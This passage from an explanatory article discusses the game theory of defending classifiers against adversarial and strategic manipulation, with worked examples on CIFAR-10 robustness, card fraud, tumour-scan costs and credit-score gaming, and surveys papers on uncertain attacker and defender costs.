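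But limiting the attacker's gain does not necessarily limit the defender's loss. In the three-size example, suppose a size 3 attack does damage of 30 but still earns the attacker only 3. As Dritsoula and colleagues point out, such a change has no strategic effect, because the extra damage depends only on the attack. Both sides keep the same mixtures, and the defender loses 6.4 per attack on average, leaving false alarms aside. But the attacker is indifferent between the three sizes, so it could use size 3 every time and still get a payoff of 1, while the defender's loss would rise to 28. The defender's equilibrium mixture therefore no longer guarantees that its average loss stays at or below the equilibrium level. To get a guarantee back, the defender has to solve the game with its own damages, which here means flagging size 3 every time.

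### When is a defence worth its price?

A defence can cost more than it saves, especially if attacks are rare. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) therefore models each side's set-up costs, running costs, rewards for success and penalties for failure.

Their motivating example is the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which labels 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network. If attackers tamper with fewer than about 17% of the images, the ordinary network makes fewer errors overall. With equal running costs, the break-even share is

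accuracy lost on unaltered images / (accuracy lost on unaltered images + accuracy gained on attacked images).

The loss is 7.9 points, so a break-even share of 17% implies a gain of about 39 points under attack.

The attacker also has a break-even point. An attack pays if its success rate is above

(running cost + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure).

If an attempt costs 1, a success earns 20 and a failure brings a penalty of 5, an attack is profitable only if it succeeds more than 6/25, or 24%, of the time. Samsinger and colleagues think the real threshold is usually near zero, because computing is cheap and the law rarely punishes failed attempts. A rational attacker then always attacks, and the defender's decision depends on what share of the inputs the attacker can reach. The researchers suggest this share could be as low as 1%, in which case the defender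 should leave the network undefended even though it expects the attacker to attack whenever possible.

That advice assumes that all errors cost the same. If an error on an attacked image costs 40 times as much as one on an unaltered image, the gain of 39 points counts 40 times as much, and the break-even share falls from 17% to 0.5%. The defender should then use the robust network even if attackers alter only 1% of the images.

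Between these extremes, both sides randomise. The attacker tampers with the share of images at which the defender does equally well with either of its two networks. The defender chooses between the networks with probabilities at which the attacker does equally well whether or not it tampers. These probabilities therefore depend on the attacker's expenses and rewards, not the defender's own. The defender must know the attacker's expenses and rewards to play this equilibrium, whereas it needs to know only its own to play a minimax strategy.

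### Several possible attackers

A defender may know roughly what kinds of attackers exist without knowing which one it faces. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, model this as a Bayesian game. The attacker belongs to one of several types, each with its own gains and losses, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and false alarms add to its losses.

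The solution needs just one number per type, the most that the defender will let that type earn on average, written G. Suppose an attack earns U if it gets through and costs the attacker L if the defender blocks it. If the defender blocks it with probability π, the attacker earns U(1 − π) − Lπ on average. This is no more than G if

π ≥ (U − G)/(U + L).

The defender calculates this probability for every type and uses the largest, or zero if they are all negative. A lower G leaves the attackers less to gain but causes more false alarms, and the best values of G balance the two.

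Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with the amounts of 284,807 card payments, 0.172% of them fraudulent. There is one type of thief, who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing otherwise, so the formula becomes π = 1 − G/amount. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of its amount. If that fraction is 0.6%, the bank should block a €700 payment about 90% of the time, and if it is 7.4%, about 10% of the time. By the formula, this limits the thief's average take to about €70 in the first case and €630 in the second, and trying for larger amounts doesn't raise it. Because the bank looks only at the amount, it also blocks about 90% of honest €700 payments in the first case. The example is meant to show the form of the solution, not to be used by a bank.

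The method can learn from labelled data how common attacks are, how common each type of attacker is and how honest customers behave. But it must be given the gains and losses for each type in advance. It handles uncertainty about which of these types is attacking, but offers no protection against an attacker of any other type.

### A wrong figure in the cost matrix

The defender may not know its own costs. Hartnett and colleagues ask whether a missed tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, and leave the answer to be decided for each application. The attacker can also get the costs wrong.

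A maxi-min attacker aims for the point where sensitive and insensitive labels have the same expected cost. With M for the assumed cost of a miss and the other RAND costs unchanged, the total probability of the sensitive classes at that point is

s = 4.00/(M + 2.02).

The true cost of a miss gives the 2% found earlier, and a wrong guess moves the target. The table shows what would happen if the attack brought every image exactly to the point it aims for, against a defender who uses the true figure of 200:

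| attacker's figure for a miss | sensitive probability aimed for | defender's label | average cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 3.9% | sensitive | 4.70 |
| **200** | 2.0% | either (a tie) | 4.70 or 20.9 |
| **400** | 1.0% | insensitive | 20.9 |

An attacker who underestimates the defender's cost of a miss leaves so much probability on the sensitive classes that the defender raises a false alarm on nearly everything and misses nothing. Overestimating that cost makes the defender miss every sensitive image, so it would serve the attacker better than knowing the true cost. Real attacks don't reach their target so precisely, but the RAND study measured a similar effect when calibration made the attacker aim for a lower probability on those classes and raised an uncalibrated defender's cost from 3.50 to 4.16.

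The defender, too, is safer overestimating the cost of a miss than underestimating it. In the two-class example, the correct threshold is a 2.4% probability of malignancy. Entering 100 for a miss instead of 200 doubles the threshold to about 4.8%, and entering 400 halves it to about 1.2%. Only scans between the correct threshold and the wrong one get a different label. By the formula of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, the extra expected cost of such a scan is 205 times the distance between its probability of malignancy and the correct threshold. The extra cost is at most 4.8 if the defender's figure is too low and 2.5 if it is too high. Scans rarely fall between the two thresholds, so the error normally adds little cost overall, but a maxi-min attacker deliberately moves scans there.

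A wrong figure can also reverse the advice from the whole game. By the earlier estimates, the calibrated maxi-min attack makes a calibrated minimum-cost defender miss about 6% of the sensitive images, and the calibrated cost-targeted attack about 1%. Misses therefore account for about 1.2 of the 3.39 in the payoff matrix and 0.2 of the 3.25. Suppose both sides act as if a miss cost 200. The real costs can then be estimated for other values:

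| real cost of a miss | defender | cost-targeted | maxi-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | minimum-cost | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| | minimum-cost, calibrated | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| **400** | minimum-cost | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| | minimum-cost, calibrated | 3.4 | 4.5 |

If the true cost of a miss is 100, the cost-targeted attack harms a calibrated defender more than the other attack does, and the defender's worst case is better without calibration (2.9) than with it (3.2). If a miss costs 400, the case for calibrating is much stronger than the original payoffs suggest. A clinic that doesn't know whether a missed tumour is 20 or 80 times as bad as a false alarm can't tell from this game whether to calibrate, but it can still see from the direction of the risk that calibrating is the more cautious choice.

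### Misjudging the attacker's expenses

Misjudging what an attack costs the attacker can do even more damage. Much of the work on this concerns strategic classification, where people alter their own data to get a favourable decision. Suppose a lender believes that applicants will spend up to €100 to get a loan, and that raising their credit score by a point costs them €10. It expects them to gain up to 10 points, so it raises the pass mark by 10. If the lender is right, the gaming doesn't change who gets a loan. But if a point costs only €5, applicants can gain up to 20 points, and people who fall up to 10 points short of the lender's original standard get loans.

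Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that this damage has no general limit. If the assumed costs of changing each feature are even slightly wrong, there is some population on which a classifier that would be perfect under those costs does no better than guessing. They choose the population to suit the error, so the damage should be smaller on most real populations.

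Their remedy is another minimax problem, in which the defender lists all the cost functions it considers plausible and trains the classifier for the worst of them. The resulting limit on the error holds as long as the true costs are on the list, even if those costs change over time. In practice, the classifier gives less weight to features that an attacker might alter at little cost. A longer list makes the guarantee more likely to hold, but it also makes the classifier more cautious.

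*Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) goes further and drops some features altogether. It proves that, for a model that predicts a number, mistakes about the cost of manipulating a feature don't matter if the model ignores that feature. A model that ignores every feature is therefore immune to such mistakes, like the defender who always outputs one sensitive label. The paper adds that this doesn't make the total error smaller, because the ignored features may carry useful information.

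The attacker's costs may also depend on the defence. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose current decisions affect the future cost of gaming, in a way the firm doesn't know exactly. For example, lax oversight can lower the cost of later manipulation. Deploying a classifier could therefore make a list of plausible costs drawn up beforehand out of date.

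### Learning costs from behaviour

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs might try to infer them from the attacks. This is called inverse game theory, but many different payoffs lead to the same behaviour. For example, an attacker who always uses the calibrated maxi-min attack might want to maximise the defender's cost, or might find that attack the easiest to run. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) therefore estimates the whole set of payoff matrices that fit the observed play.

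Mixed strategies make the problem worse. In the three-size example, attackers choose size 2 three times as often as size 3 because ordinary users do, and the overall level of those shares depends on the defender's cost of false alarms. If the rewards were 1, 1.5 and 2, the attackers' shares would stay the same and only the defender's probabilities would change. An observer can therefore learn more from the attackers' choices about the defender's costs than about the attackers' own. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), which recovers reward functions from observed play, describes its use in cybersecurity as inferring the defender's objectives from its encounters with attackers.

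A defender can learn more about an attacker's costs by experimenting than by watching. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the player who moves first learns the other's cost function during play, weighing the information gained from each move against the move's cost. For a classifier, an informative move might be a deliberately lenient rule, which could add a lot to the defender's total cost if each miss costs 200.

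*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies an outside party who changes the game by offering players payments that depend on their actions, then infers their utilities from how they respond. The players don't have to be in equilibrium, but they must learn well enough that, over time, they do about as well as they would have with their best fixed action. Instead of paying attackers, a hospital could set up decoy systems that change what an attack appears to earn and watch which ones they target.
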